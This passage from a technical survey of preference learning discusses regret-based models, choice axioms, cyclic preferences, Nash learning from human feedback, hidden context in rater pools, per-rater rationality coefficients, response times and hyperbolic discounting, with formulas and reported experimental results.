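For a single prompt and a finished answer, the choice between partial return and regret makes little difference. It matters more when people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning, because they have to imagine how it will continue. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, adapt the regret model to this case. They compare the best achievable value at a point in the text with the value of the next step $o$ when the model that actually wrote the text carries on from there. If $q$ is the text so far,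 μ is the policy that wrote it, and λ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ mean the same as in DPO, then

$$\text{regret}(q,o) = V^*(q) - Q^{\mu}(q,o) = -\lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)} - D(\mu \,\|\, \pi^*)\right]$$

The logarithm is the score that DPO uses. The extra term $D$ measures how far the writer is likely to depart from the ideal policy in the rest of the text, so a promising step counts for less if the writer would probably spoil it. Like the belief-based model, this accounts for the imperfection of whoever produced the behaviour. In practice, Kim and colleagues estimate $D$ from the one continuation they have. When they don't know which model wrote the text, they assume the writer was certain to produce that text.

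The experiments used models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 16,000 pairs of answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges answers to ordinary requests, the larger model won 55% of comparisons when trained with the regret method, 52% with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation and 33% with DPO, after a correction for length. On Arena-Hard, a harder test, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation scored 64%, the regret method 60% and DPO 45%. The regret method also beat DPO on most, but not all, mathematics tests.

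Kim and colleagues also tested what the regret method assumes about unfinished work. They removed the ending, including the answer, from correct solutions to mathematics problems and added training pairs in which the complete solution was preferred to the shortened one. The extra pairs raised DPO's accuracy on a set of school-level problems by 3 to 5 percentage points but hardly changed the accuracy of the regret method, which was already higher. They conclude that the regret formula favours reasoning that reaches its answer by design, while DPO has to learn this from examples.

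The general preference data were synthetic, and in the mathematics data the preferred solution was simply the correct one. The gains therefore show that the formula is useful for training, but not that people judge text by regret. The language-model experiment by Assmus and colleagues has a similar limit. They trained a model to produce less toxic text by comparing single sentences instead of whole passages, and this method became more efficient relative to the alternatives as the passages grew longer. But a toxicity classifier scored each sentence by itself, without estimating what would follow, so the experiment doesn't show whether people take the future into account.

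## Can one score per option explain what people choose?

The Boltzmann formula gives each option one value, and only the differences between values affect the choice. The regret model changes what the value measures but keeps this structure. People can choose in ways that this structure cannot explain, whatever the value measures.

### Similar options

Under the Boltzmann formula, as under Luce's choice axiom, the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. Economists call this the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The usual counterexample is a commuter who drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. All three options have the same value, so the formula predicts that the commuter will take each a third of the time, whatever β is. More plausibly, they will still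 drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. Fang and colleagues note that researchers often use the axiom anyway because it keeps the mathematics tractable.

This problem affects demonstrations, where the person chooses among all possible trajectories and most of them have near-duplicates. It doesn't affect someone comparing two chatbot answers, because those are the only options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an obstacle with one path round the left and an equally good one round the right. The formula predicts that a person goes left half the time. If we add two more paths on the right, close to the first, the predicted chance of going left drops to a quarter. Real tasks are uneven in the same way, since a movement through open space has many more near-duplicates than one that squeezes between two obstacles.

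A learner that uses the formula will therefore be too confident or not confident enough in its conclusions. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely: the person values going left at 1 and going right at 0, or the reverse. If β = 1 and there is one path on the left and three on the right, it concludes the following.

| What the person does | Probability that they prefer that side, counting four paths | Counting the three right-hand paths as one |
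|---|---|---|
| Goes left | 81% | 73% |
| Takes one of the right-hand paths | 63% | 73% |

It learns too much from a demonstration with few neighbours and too little from one with many.

The model that Bobu and colleagues propose, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by the amount of similar company it has:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\phi(\xi))}}{\int s(\phi(\xi), \bar{\xi})\, d\bar{\xi}}$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ lists the trajectory's features, such as its length and its distance from the obstacle. $s$ measures how similar another trajectory $\bar{\xi}$ is to $\xi$, and it decreases along a bell curve as their features differ more. The researchers set the curve's width automatically from a sample of trajectories. If the three right-hand paths have identical features, each one's weight is divided by three, so together they count as a single option. If no trajectory resembles any other, LESS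 is the same as the Boltzmann model.

To test it on people, the researchers recruited 80 participants online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Some participants saw a grid with one good path on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5% of them went left. Another 37 participants saw a second grid with two extra paths on the right. The first group's result gives the relative appeal of the two sides, so each model can predict the second group's choices even if no one knows why people prefer one side.

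| | Share going left |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann prediction | 23% |
| LESS prediction | 47.5% |
| Observed | 41% |

People's choices differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. The test is rough, with 37 participants, so the extra paths may still have had some effect. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

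It is less clear whether LESS helps a robot infer preferences. In simulation, each model recovered the reward better when the simulated person followed that same model, so the benefit depends on people behaving as LESS predicts. In a test with real people, 12 participants guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. A learner can't list every movement such an arm could make, so it uses a random sample, and its conclusions can vary with the sample. With a single demonstration and samples of 10 to 100 movements, the conclusions for the laptop task varied less under LESS than under the Boltzmann model. With 300 or more movements, there was no difference. When the learner pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent, apparently because a handful of demonstrations with few similar alternatives dominated its conclusions every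 time. The participants' true reward functions were unknown, so these tests measured consistency, not accuracy. LESS also requires someone to decide which features make two movements similar.

### Preferences that run in a circle

If each option has one score, a person who usually prefers A to B and B to C must usually prefer A to C. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people broke this rule. He offered them pairs from a series of five gambles, in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. He showed the chances as slices of a disc, which made neighbouring gambles look about equally likely to win. Some participants chose the bigger prize when the gambles were neighbours but the better chance when they came from opposite ends. Their preferences formed a cycle, because they preferred each gamble to the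 next one in the series but the last to the first. People will do this if they choose by the prize unless the chances clearly differ. Raheja and Pochhi give the same general explanation for cycles in feedback on chatbots, that different attributes matter most in different comparisons.

Later critics doubted that Tversky's data show this. He had selected his eight participants from 18 people because a preliminary test suggested they would be inconsistent. When Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data in 1985, they found a statistically significant violation for only one of the eight. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that someone whose ranking varies from moment to moment can appear to have circular preferences even if every momentary ranking is consistent. They found that the data from many studies claiming intransitive choice were consistent with this explanation. *Multiple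 latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains apparent cycles in language models' choices in a similar way.

But the criticism doesn't establish that people's choices are transitive. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) points out that the usual tests, including Iverson and Falmagne's, start from the hypothesis that choices are transitive and check for violations. A test may find no violations only because there were too few data. Positive evidence for transitivity requires a test that starts from the hypothesis that choices are not transitive.

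Groups can produce cycles even if every member is consistent. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the classic case, in which three raters rank three answers as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | a | b | c |
| Rater 2 | b | c | a |
| Rater 3 | c | a | b |

Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. This is a Condorcet cycle, and a reward model trained on the pooled answers cannot reproduce it.

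Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can reproduce the majority's preferences if and only if there is no such cycle. They also prove that, with at least three raters, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The second proof assumes that each rater draws a ranking at random, with better answers more likely to come near the top, so its result describes that model of disagreement rather than measured preferences. It also guarantees only that at least one cycle exists, possibly among answers nobody would want a chatbot to give.

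One score per option can fail to explain people's choices even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that people prefer one answer to another equal the difference in score, so the log-odds for A over C must equal the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example that breaks this rule. With one choice of numbers, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 88% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time. The first two log-odds are about 0.4 and 2, which add up to 2.4, so for the scores to fit, people would have to prefer A to C about 92% of the time. In Xing's account, the gap between A and C is large but hard to notice.

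A developer can still fit the Bradley-Terry model to these data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that the fit converges to the closest preferences that scores can represent. In Xing's example, the closest scores rank B above A, although most people prefer A to both other options.

Xing analysed human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and found a larger cyclic component (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) than chance would produce. Xing attributes it to limited attention, but the votes came from many people, so a mixture of tastes could also produce it. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, say that violations of the usual assumption are common across paired-comparison data and that researchers rarely check for them. The case against a single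 score is therefore fairly strong for pooled data but still disputed for individuals.

### Doing without the score

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, a network that takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first answer. Because the network processes both answers together, it can represent cyclic preferences.

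Without a score to maximise, training needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues look for the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. This is a game in which two players each submit a policy and the payoff is the share of comparisons won. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone, and π* wins at least half the time against anything. For the three raters above, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time.

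In the example that Munos and colleagues use, three types of rater each have one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent. Type 1 prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, type 2 prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and type 3 prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. Suppose they make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population. A reward model puts $y_1$ slightly ahead, so a policy that only maximises reward always gives $y_1$. If type 1 becomes slightly more common than the other two, the policy switches to always giving $y_2$. The Nash solution gives the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time, and a small change in the population moves these shares only a little. (In ordinary RLHF, the penalty for drifting from the reference policy softens the switch.)

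A preference model should also depend less on which answers the developers collected, because it estimates the preference for each pair separately. A reward model scores each answer relative to the others in its training data. In Xing's example, B ranks first only because the data include B's easy wins over C, and A ranks first if C is removed.

During training, the policy writes one answer, a rival policy writes another, and the preference model's estimate serves as the reward. Munos and colleagues tried several rivals on a summarisation task, with a large language model as the judge. The best rival was a blend of the current policy and the initial policy.

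| Rival during training | Share of comparisons won against ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|
| Blend, mostly the current policy | 60% |
| The current policy itself | 49% |
| The starting policy | 15% |

They warn that the comparison is not fair, because they had not tuned each method's settings and the two approaches rely on different learned models. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in training a policy against itself and proposes a more stable version.

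Preferences are harder to learn without a single score per option. For 100 answers to one prompt, the Bradley-Terry model has 99 numbers to learn, whereas an unrestricted table of preferences has 4,950. A network can share information between similar pairs, but it still has a more complicated pattern to learn. As a compromise, the General Preference Model described in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) gives each answer several numbers instead of one, which is enough to represent cycles.

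More seriously, a win rate doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) object in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that Nash learning cannot distinguish an answer that some people love and others hate from one that nearly everyone finds acceptable. They replace the average win rate with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. In their experiments, this improved safety without a significant drop in the win rate.

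Nash learning does not necessarily protect minorities either. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, it mixes answers only when no answer beats each of the others by majority. If one does, even with 51% of the vote against each, the policy always gives that answer.

### Many raters read as one

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit of utility, 40% prefer answer B by 10 units, and everyone picks the answer they prefer. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. But B's average utility is higher than A's by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units. Nash learning would also choose A.

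The result would be better if people made mistakes. If the raters followed the Boltzmann model with β = 1, those who mildly prefer A would choose it only 73% of the time, and B would win 56% of all comparisons. Mistakes can show how much people care, but only if people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Even then, very strong preferences are hard to tell apart, because raters would choose their preferred option almost every time whether they preferred it by 10 or by 100.

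Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. It can be who the rater is, which instructions they had, what they knew, or a passing error of judgement. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the chatbot is trained with a reward model fitted to users' comparisons, it mentions the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

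What does the Bradley-Terry model learn from such a mixture? Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, it ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a rule from the theory of voting. Apart from a constant, this is the answer's average win rate against all the others:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. The reason is that the loss is at its minimum when, for every answer,

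$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat{u}(a) - \hat{u}(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

where $\hat{u}$ is the learned score. (This leaves out a small term that keeps the scores finite.) The left side is the number of wins the scores predict, and it is larger for answers with higher scores. The answer with the most actual wins must therefore have the highest score.

With two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote. With more, the result also depends on the other answers. Suppose we add eight mediocre answers that everyone finds equally good. The 60% rank A first, then B, then the eight. The 40% rank B first, then the eight, then A. A now wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 93%, so the reward model ranks B first, although most people still prefer A to B. The Borda count reflects some of the minority's strong preference for B, but only because it depends on how many answers people rank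 between B and A, which isn't a measure of how much they care.

This also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended B was the worst answer, B's win rate would fall to 40% and A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count agrees with average utility if hidden context independently adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Without a condition like this, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, because different utilities can produce the same comparisons. In the first example, if the 40% preferred B by 1 unit instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but A would have the higher average. Average utility also may not be the right target. It requires a common scale for different people's preferences, and the researchers warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

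### Learning a spread of scores

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, is to have the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, it gives a mean $\hat\mu$ and a standard deviation $\hat s$, and the probability that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\hat\mu(a) - \hat\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\hat s(a)^2 + \hat s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread indicates an answer that people judge by different standards. It does not shrink to zero as data accumulate, because it represents disagreement and not a lack of evidence. A second version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

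The researchers tested both on a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of it, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The reward models received no information about which instruction applied to which comparison. For the test, the researchers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

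| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the level an answer has a 1% chance of scoring below. An answer that is very helpful but harmful has a wide spread of possible scores, so its cautious score is low. Most of the improvement came from this caution, since the categorical model did worse than the standard one when it used average scores. The other version showed the same pattern, with its rate falling from 30.5% to 20.3%. These results are for reward models, which the researchers did not use to train a chatbot.

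The method also detected the mixture without any information about it. In the version with a mean and a standard deviation, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. Hidden context clearly matters in this real dataset, although the developers created that context themselves by mixing two sets of instructions.

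### Which raters want what?

A spread of scores shows that people disagree, but not who disagrees with whom. Anonymous comparisons can't show this in general. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, so B is everyone's second choice. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, so A is everyone's second choice. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so the comparisons can't distinguish them. The same splits would occur if nobody had a preference and everyone guessed.

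Asking each person to rank all three answers would distinguish these cases. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues argued more generally that comparisons of two answers can be insufficient when groups of raters differ and nobody records who belongs to which. Raheja and Pochhi say that identifying the types requires rankings of three or more answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the question of whether a split vote reflects lasting differences between people or a forced choice between answers they consider equal. Letting raters answer "about the same" would help distinguish these two explanations.

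Some methods infer the groups anyway. They assume a fixed number of groups, guess which group gave each answer, fit a separate policy to each group, and repeat the last two steps until the guesses settle. This needs extra structure in the data, such as several answers from the same person. Fang and colleagues call such mixtures of groups "notoriously difficult to analyze".

Developers can do better if they know each rater's type. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers data in which a member of every type has judged every pair. A method similar to DPO can then learn the policy that is best for the average reward, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Developers can instead fit a reward model for each type, average the models' scores, and use the average to relabel the data. This uses every comparison but assumes that the types' scores share a scale.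 If one type is more careless than another, its scores will lie closer together, as if its members had weaker preferences, and will count for less in the average.

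## How much should each answer be trusted?

A careless group of raters can look like a group with weak preferences because the Boltzmann formula contains only the product of β and the difference in reward. With one source of feedback, a developer can therefore set β to 1 and fit the scale of the rewards to the data. With unlimited data, a wrong β then doesn't change the ranking of policies.

With several sources, β determines how much each one counts. Suppose A is either 1 better or 1 worse than B, with equal prior probability. Each answer then moves the log-odds towards the chosen option by the rater's β. If a careful rater with β = 2 picks A and three careless raters with β = 0.5 pick B, the log-odds that A is better are 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, a probability of 62%. A learner that assumes β = 1 for everyone gets 1 − 3 = −2, a probability of 12%. Multiplying all the βs by the same number still only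 rescales the rewards, but changing the ratios between them can change which option the learner favours.

β also matters for a single source if something else fixes the scale of the rewards, such as a prior. It then controls how confident the learner becomes after a few answers.

### A separate β for each type of feedback

Researchers often use one fixed β for every type of feedback, although steering a robot may be much harder than comparing two clips. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They gave a person a known reward function, asked the person to give feedback as if that reward were their own, and picked the β that made the feedback most probable.

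Their simulations used a 10-by-10 grid with four colours of tile. Each reward function gave every colour a value, and all had the same overall size, which fixed the scale. The learner received five pieces of feedback for each of four known reward functions, then inferred an unknown one from five more. When the simulated person was Boltzmann-rational, the learner's estimates of β were off by only about 0.05 on average, and it did about as well as a learner given the true β. A learner that assumed β = 1 did much worse when the person was noisier than β = 1 implies.

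Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. If someone mistakenly picks the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 1, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of 27% when β is 1 but only 0.7% when β is 5. A learner with β set to 5 will therefore nearly rule out the true reward function after one mistake, while a learner with β set too low just stays uncertain for longer. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side for this reason. Their proof that a low β is harmless when the person chooses perfectly leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, so the simulations are better evidence. Underestimating β did make the inferred reward values less accurate, although the resulting policies were about as good.

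Ghosal and colleagues tested whether fitting β can make up for a systematic bias. They simulated people who were short-sighted, people who gave too much weight to the most intense moments, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about chance events. For demonstrations, fitting β helped with the first two biases. The results below are for a simulated person with both. A regret of 0 means acting as well as with the true reward, and 1 means acting at random.

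| What the learner assumes | Regret |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality, β = 1 | 0.37 |
| Boltzmann rationality, fitted β | 0.11 |
| The correct model of both biases | 0.05 |

The last two differ by less than the margin of error. Part of the benefit probably comes from caution alone, because a fixed β of 0.5 also narrowed the gap for short-sighted demonstrations.

Fitting β did not help with optimism, because the best value varied from one reward function to another and the calibration did not carry over to the unknown reward. When the optimism or pessimism was extreme, the Boltzmann model fitted the person's behaviour about equally badly under every reward function, so the learner couldn't identify the true one. For an extremely short-sighted person, by contrast, the model fitted well and the calibration carried over, but many different rewards explained the behaviour equally well, and the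 learner still did worse than one with the correct model.

How much a bias distorts an answer also depends on the type of feedback. Optimism about chance events distorts a demonstration, because demonstrating requires planning, but it shouldn't affect a comparison between two finished trajectories.

β also changes which type of feedback a learner should ask for. Even if people are equally noisy at everything, comparisons are more informative when β is low and demonstrations are more informative when it is high. A noisy person who can choose any trajectory will often produce one that reveals little, whereas the learner can select two revealing trajectories for a comparison. The usual order of demonstrations first and comparisons later is therefore a poor rule for people who find it hard to demonstrate the task.

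Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people. Participants gave demonstrations by steering with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and they kept moving in the same direction if they pressed nothing. They had unlimited time for comparisons. The researchers fitted β to each person's feedback on four reward functions and tested the learner on a fifth. Fitting β, rather than setting it to 1, improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and helped even more when the learner chose which type of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). It made no detectable difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

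These results fit the simulations, but the researchers deliberately made demonstrating difficult, and the 35 trials came from only seven people. The calibration also depends on people pursuing a reward someone else has given them. They may be more or less careful about things they want themselves.

### Careful raters and careless ones

β can also vary between raters or with their expertise, as in several earlier papers cited in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026). Each rater $i$ has their own coefficient $\beta_i$ in the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer can fit the rewards and all the $\beta_i$ together, after setting one rater's β to 1 to fix the scale. A model of expertise can also let $\beta_i$ depend on the subject, so that a chemist's answers count for more on chemistry than on poetry.

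Suppose one rater prefers A to B 88% of the time and another does so 62% of the time. Their log-odds are about 2 and 0.5, so if they share the same reward function, the first rater's β is four times the second's. But the second rater might be just as careful and care a quarter as much about the difference between A and B. Assuming that everyone shares one reward function is especially risky for people with unusual tastes. If a rater often disagrees with the others, their best-fitting β will be low, and the learner will treat a minority view as noise.

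### What response times add

Choices alone cannot separate caring less from being less careful, but the time people take to choose might. The *drift-diffusion model*, which is standard in psychology, describes a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. The running total fluctuates at random but tends to drift towards the better option, at a speed $v$ equal to the difference in value. The person decides when the total reaches a threshold $b$ on one side or the other. A cautious person has a high threshold. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use these formulas for the choice and the average time:

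$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b\tanh(bv)}{v}$$

The first is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2b. Two people can make the same choices at very different speeds.

| Person | Difference in value $v$ | Threshold $b$ | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares more, decides hastily | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Cares less, decides cautiously | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

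Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices reveal only the product $bv$, and that response times make it possible to find $b$ and $v$ separately. Separating them relies on the model's assumption that everyone's evidence is equally noisy, because someone with half another person's drift, threshold and noise would make the same choices in the same time.

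Response times help most when preferences are strong. With $b = 1$, a person chooses the better option 99.8% of the time if the difference in value is 3 and 99.97% of the time if it is 4. Telling these cases apart would take thousands of choices but only a few dozen response times, which average 0.33 and 0.25. Sawarni and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error of a method that uses only choices grows exponentially with the size of the reward, while that of their method grows much more slowly.

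Response times could help when a majority slightly prefers A and a minority strongly prefers B, because the minority should answer faster. Echenique and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the average preference from choices and response times, even if each rater is anonymous and answers only once, provided that all raters have the same threshold.

They tested their method on data from 98 people who had chosen between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They tried to recover the average of these people's individual preferences from up to 5,000 anonymous answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, the method reached 0.998, compared with about 0.994 using choices alone. The gain was small, and the simpler method already did well. The researchers had estimated the individual preferences with the Bradley-Terry model, so the test doesn't check whether response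 times measure how much people care.

Someone comparing two long chatbot answers spends much of the time reading. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore use only the order of response times, and only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one rater on texts of similar length. Within a group, they treat a faster answer as a stronger preference. Let $s_1$ be the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score in the faster comparison, and $s_2$ the same difference in the slower one. Training makes this probability as high as possible:

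$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator represents a dummy comparison with strength 0, ranked last. Including it encourages the model to score preferred answers above rejected ones. If $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, the formula gives 0.49, and swapping them gives 0.22. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases. For a group with only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

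In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry using 61% to 83% of the data. The researchers then trained reward models on MultiPref, for which 227 people judged pairs of chatbot answers, with four judgements per pair. They tried several ways of ranking comparisons by strength and scored the resulting models on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models.

| What determines the ranking | Score |
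|---|---|
| No ranking (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Strength stated by the rater | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6% |

Ranking by response time was no better than ranking at random, and worse than not ranking at all. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because the recorded times included other work, such as justifying the choice. For a typical rater, response time correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among raters. Response times might still be useful when people only have to choose, but there is little reason so far to rely on them for long texts. Ranking by agreement worked better, though it requires several people to judge each pair, and agreement measures how widely people share a preference rather than how strongly any one of them holds it.

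### Lowering β for answers that look biased

A careful rater can still fall for a particular trick question. Horter and colleagues therefore give each answer its own β, based on how likely a language model thinks it is that the answer reflects a cognitive bias:

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

$D$ is the estimated probability of bias, θ is a threshold, and $k$ sets how sharply β falls as $D$ passes θ. With the values used for the larger dataset, $k = 30$ and θ = 0.4, β works almost like an on-off switch, falling from 0.95 when $D$ is 0.3 to 0.05 when $D$ is 0.5.

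The researchers used two datasets of questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring (relying too much on the first piece of information). BRU has 205 questions covering 8 biases. CogBias has about 30,000 test cases, and they used the ones for 29 biases. They reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the one a biased person would choose. Simulated raters, rather than people, gave the feedback, and by default they chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, used it to fine-tune a language model, and counted how often the language model answered new questions correctly.

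| Training | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 41% |
| Fixed β = 1 | 2% | 10% |
| β adjusted for each answer | 68% | 49% |

On BRU, which had only 21 test questions, the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant. Other fixed values of β did as badly as β = 1, as expected if a common β only rescales the reward, and random values failed too. With five biased choices for each correct one, the adjusted method still scored 54% on CogBias. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed.

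A low β can only discount a biased answer. It can't turn that answer into evidence for the other option, because β never falls below zero in this formula. Let $g$ be the correct answer's score minus the biased answer's score. With three biased choices and one correct choice, the loss for a question is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta_c\, g) - 3\log\sigma(-\beta_b\, g)$$

where $\beta_c$ and $\beta_b$ are the coefficients for the correct and biased choices. The slope at $g = 0$ is $(3\beta_b - \beta_c)/2$, so the correct answer ends up with the higher score only if $\beta_c$ is more than three times $\beta_b$. If every rater chooses the biased answer, no positive β will make the correct one win.

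Horter and colleagues don't address this objection directly. The closest they come is basing β on the chosen answer rather than the question, so someone who avoids the trap keeps a high β. In a test on BRU, a version that based β only on the question got 9% right, about the same as a fixed β, while a version that based it only on the chosen answer got 55%. The method can therefore amplify a correct minority, but only if there is one.

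The judge may also be biased. Horter and colleagues reply that an imperfect judge is good enough. On CogBias, the judge rated the biased choice as more likely to be biased in 82% of pairs. When they added random noise that reduced this to 57%, the adjustments to β still helped more than they hurt. For the four biases the judge was worst at detecting, training with adjusted βs did no worse than with a fixed β. But the fixed β had left the model with almost no correct answers overall, so there was little room to do worse.

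Random noise is also an easier test than bias, because a judge that shares the raters' bias will make the same mistakes they do. Before training on CogBias, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores for those. That step requires correct answers, which are available for probability puzzles but not for questions of taste. The simulated raters split three to one on every question, so all the information about which answer deserved more weight came from the judge. The researchers didn't compare the method with training on the judge's verdicts alone, so the experiment doesn't show what human feedback would add.

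## How are systematic errors in planning and valuing modelled?

A low β makes a learner give less weight to a person's choices, but it can't represent errors that consistently go in the same direction. Suppose someone values a café meal at 1 more than a box of doughnuts, yet eats doughnuts on eight days out of ten. No positive β makes doughnuts the more likely choice, so a learner that doesn't know the person's values will conclude that they prefer doughnuts.

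The model also assumes that mistakes are independent. With β = 1, a person takes the worse of these two options 27% of the time, so the chance of doing it eight times in a row is about one in 37,000. But the cause of the first mistake is often still there the next day, which makes repeating it more likely than the model predicts.

Most of the replacements keep the exponential for small slips and change the calculation of value that goes into it.

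### Changing one's mind as temptation gets closer

The simplest model of short-sightedness lowers the discount factor γ. In another, the person adds up rewards for the next $h$ steps and ignores later ones. Neither explains why people make plans and then abandon them. With ordinary discounting, \$110 tomorrow is worth 1.1γ times as much as \$100 today, and the same ratio holds for \$110 in 31 days against \$100 in 30, so someone who prefers to wait in one case must prefer to wait in the other.

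*Hyperbolic discounting* divides a reward that is $d$ days away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. Suppose $k = 1$ and the person can have \$100 today or \$110 tomorrow. The \$110 is worth only \$55 to them now, so they take the \$100. If the same choice is between day 30 and day 31, the \$100 is worth \$3.23 now and the \$110 is worth \$3.44, so the person plans to wait for the \$110 but takes the \$100 when day 30 arrives.

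Do people foresee that they will change their minds? Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model both possibilities with one pair of equations:

$$\mathrm{EU}(s,a,d) = \frac{R(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left[\mathrm{EU}(s',a',d+1)\right]$$

$$P(a \mid s,d) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathrm{EU}(s,a,d)}$$

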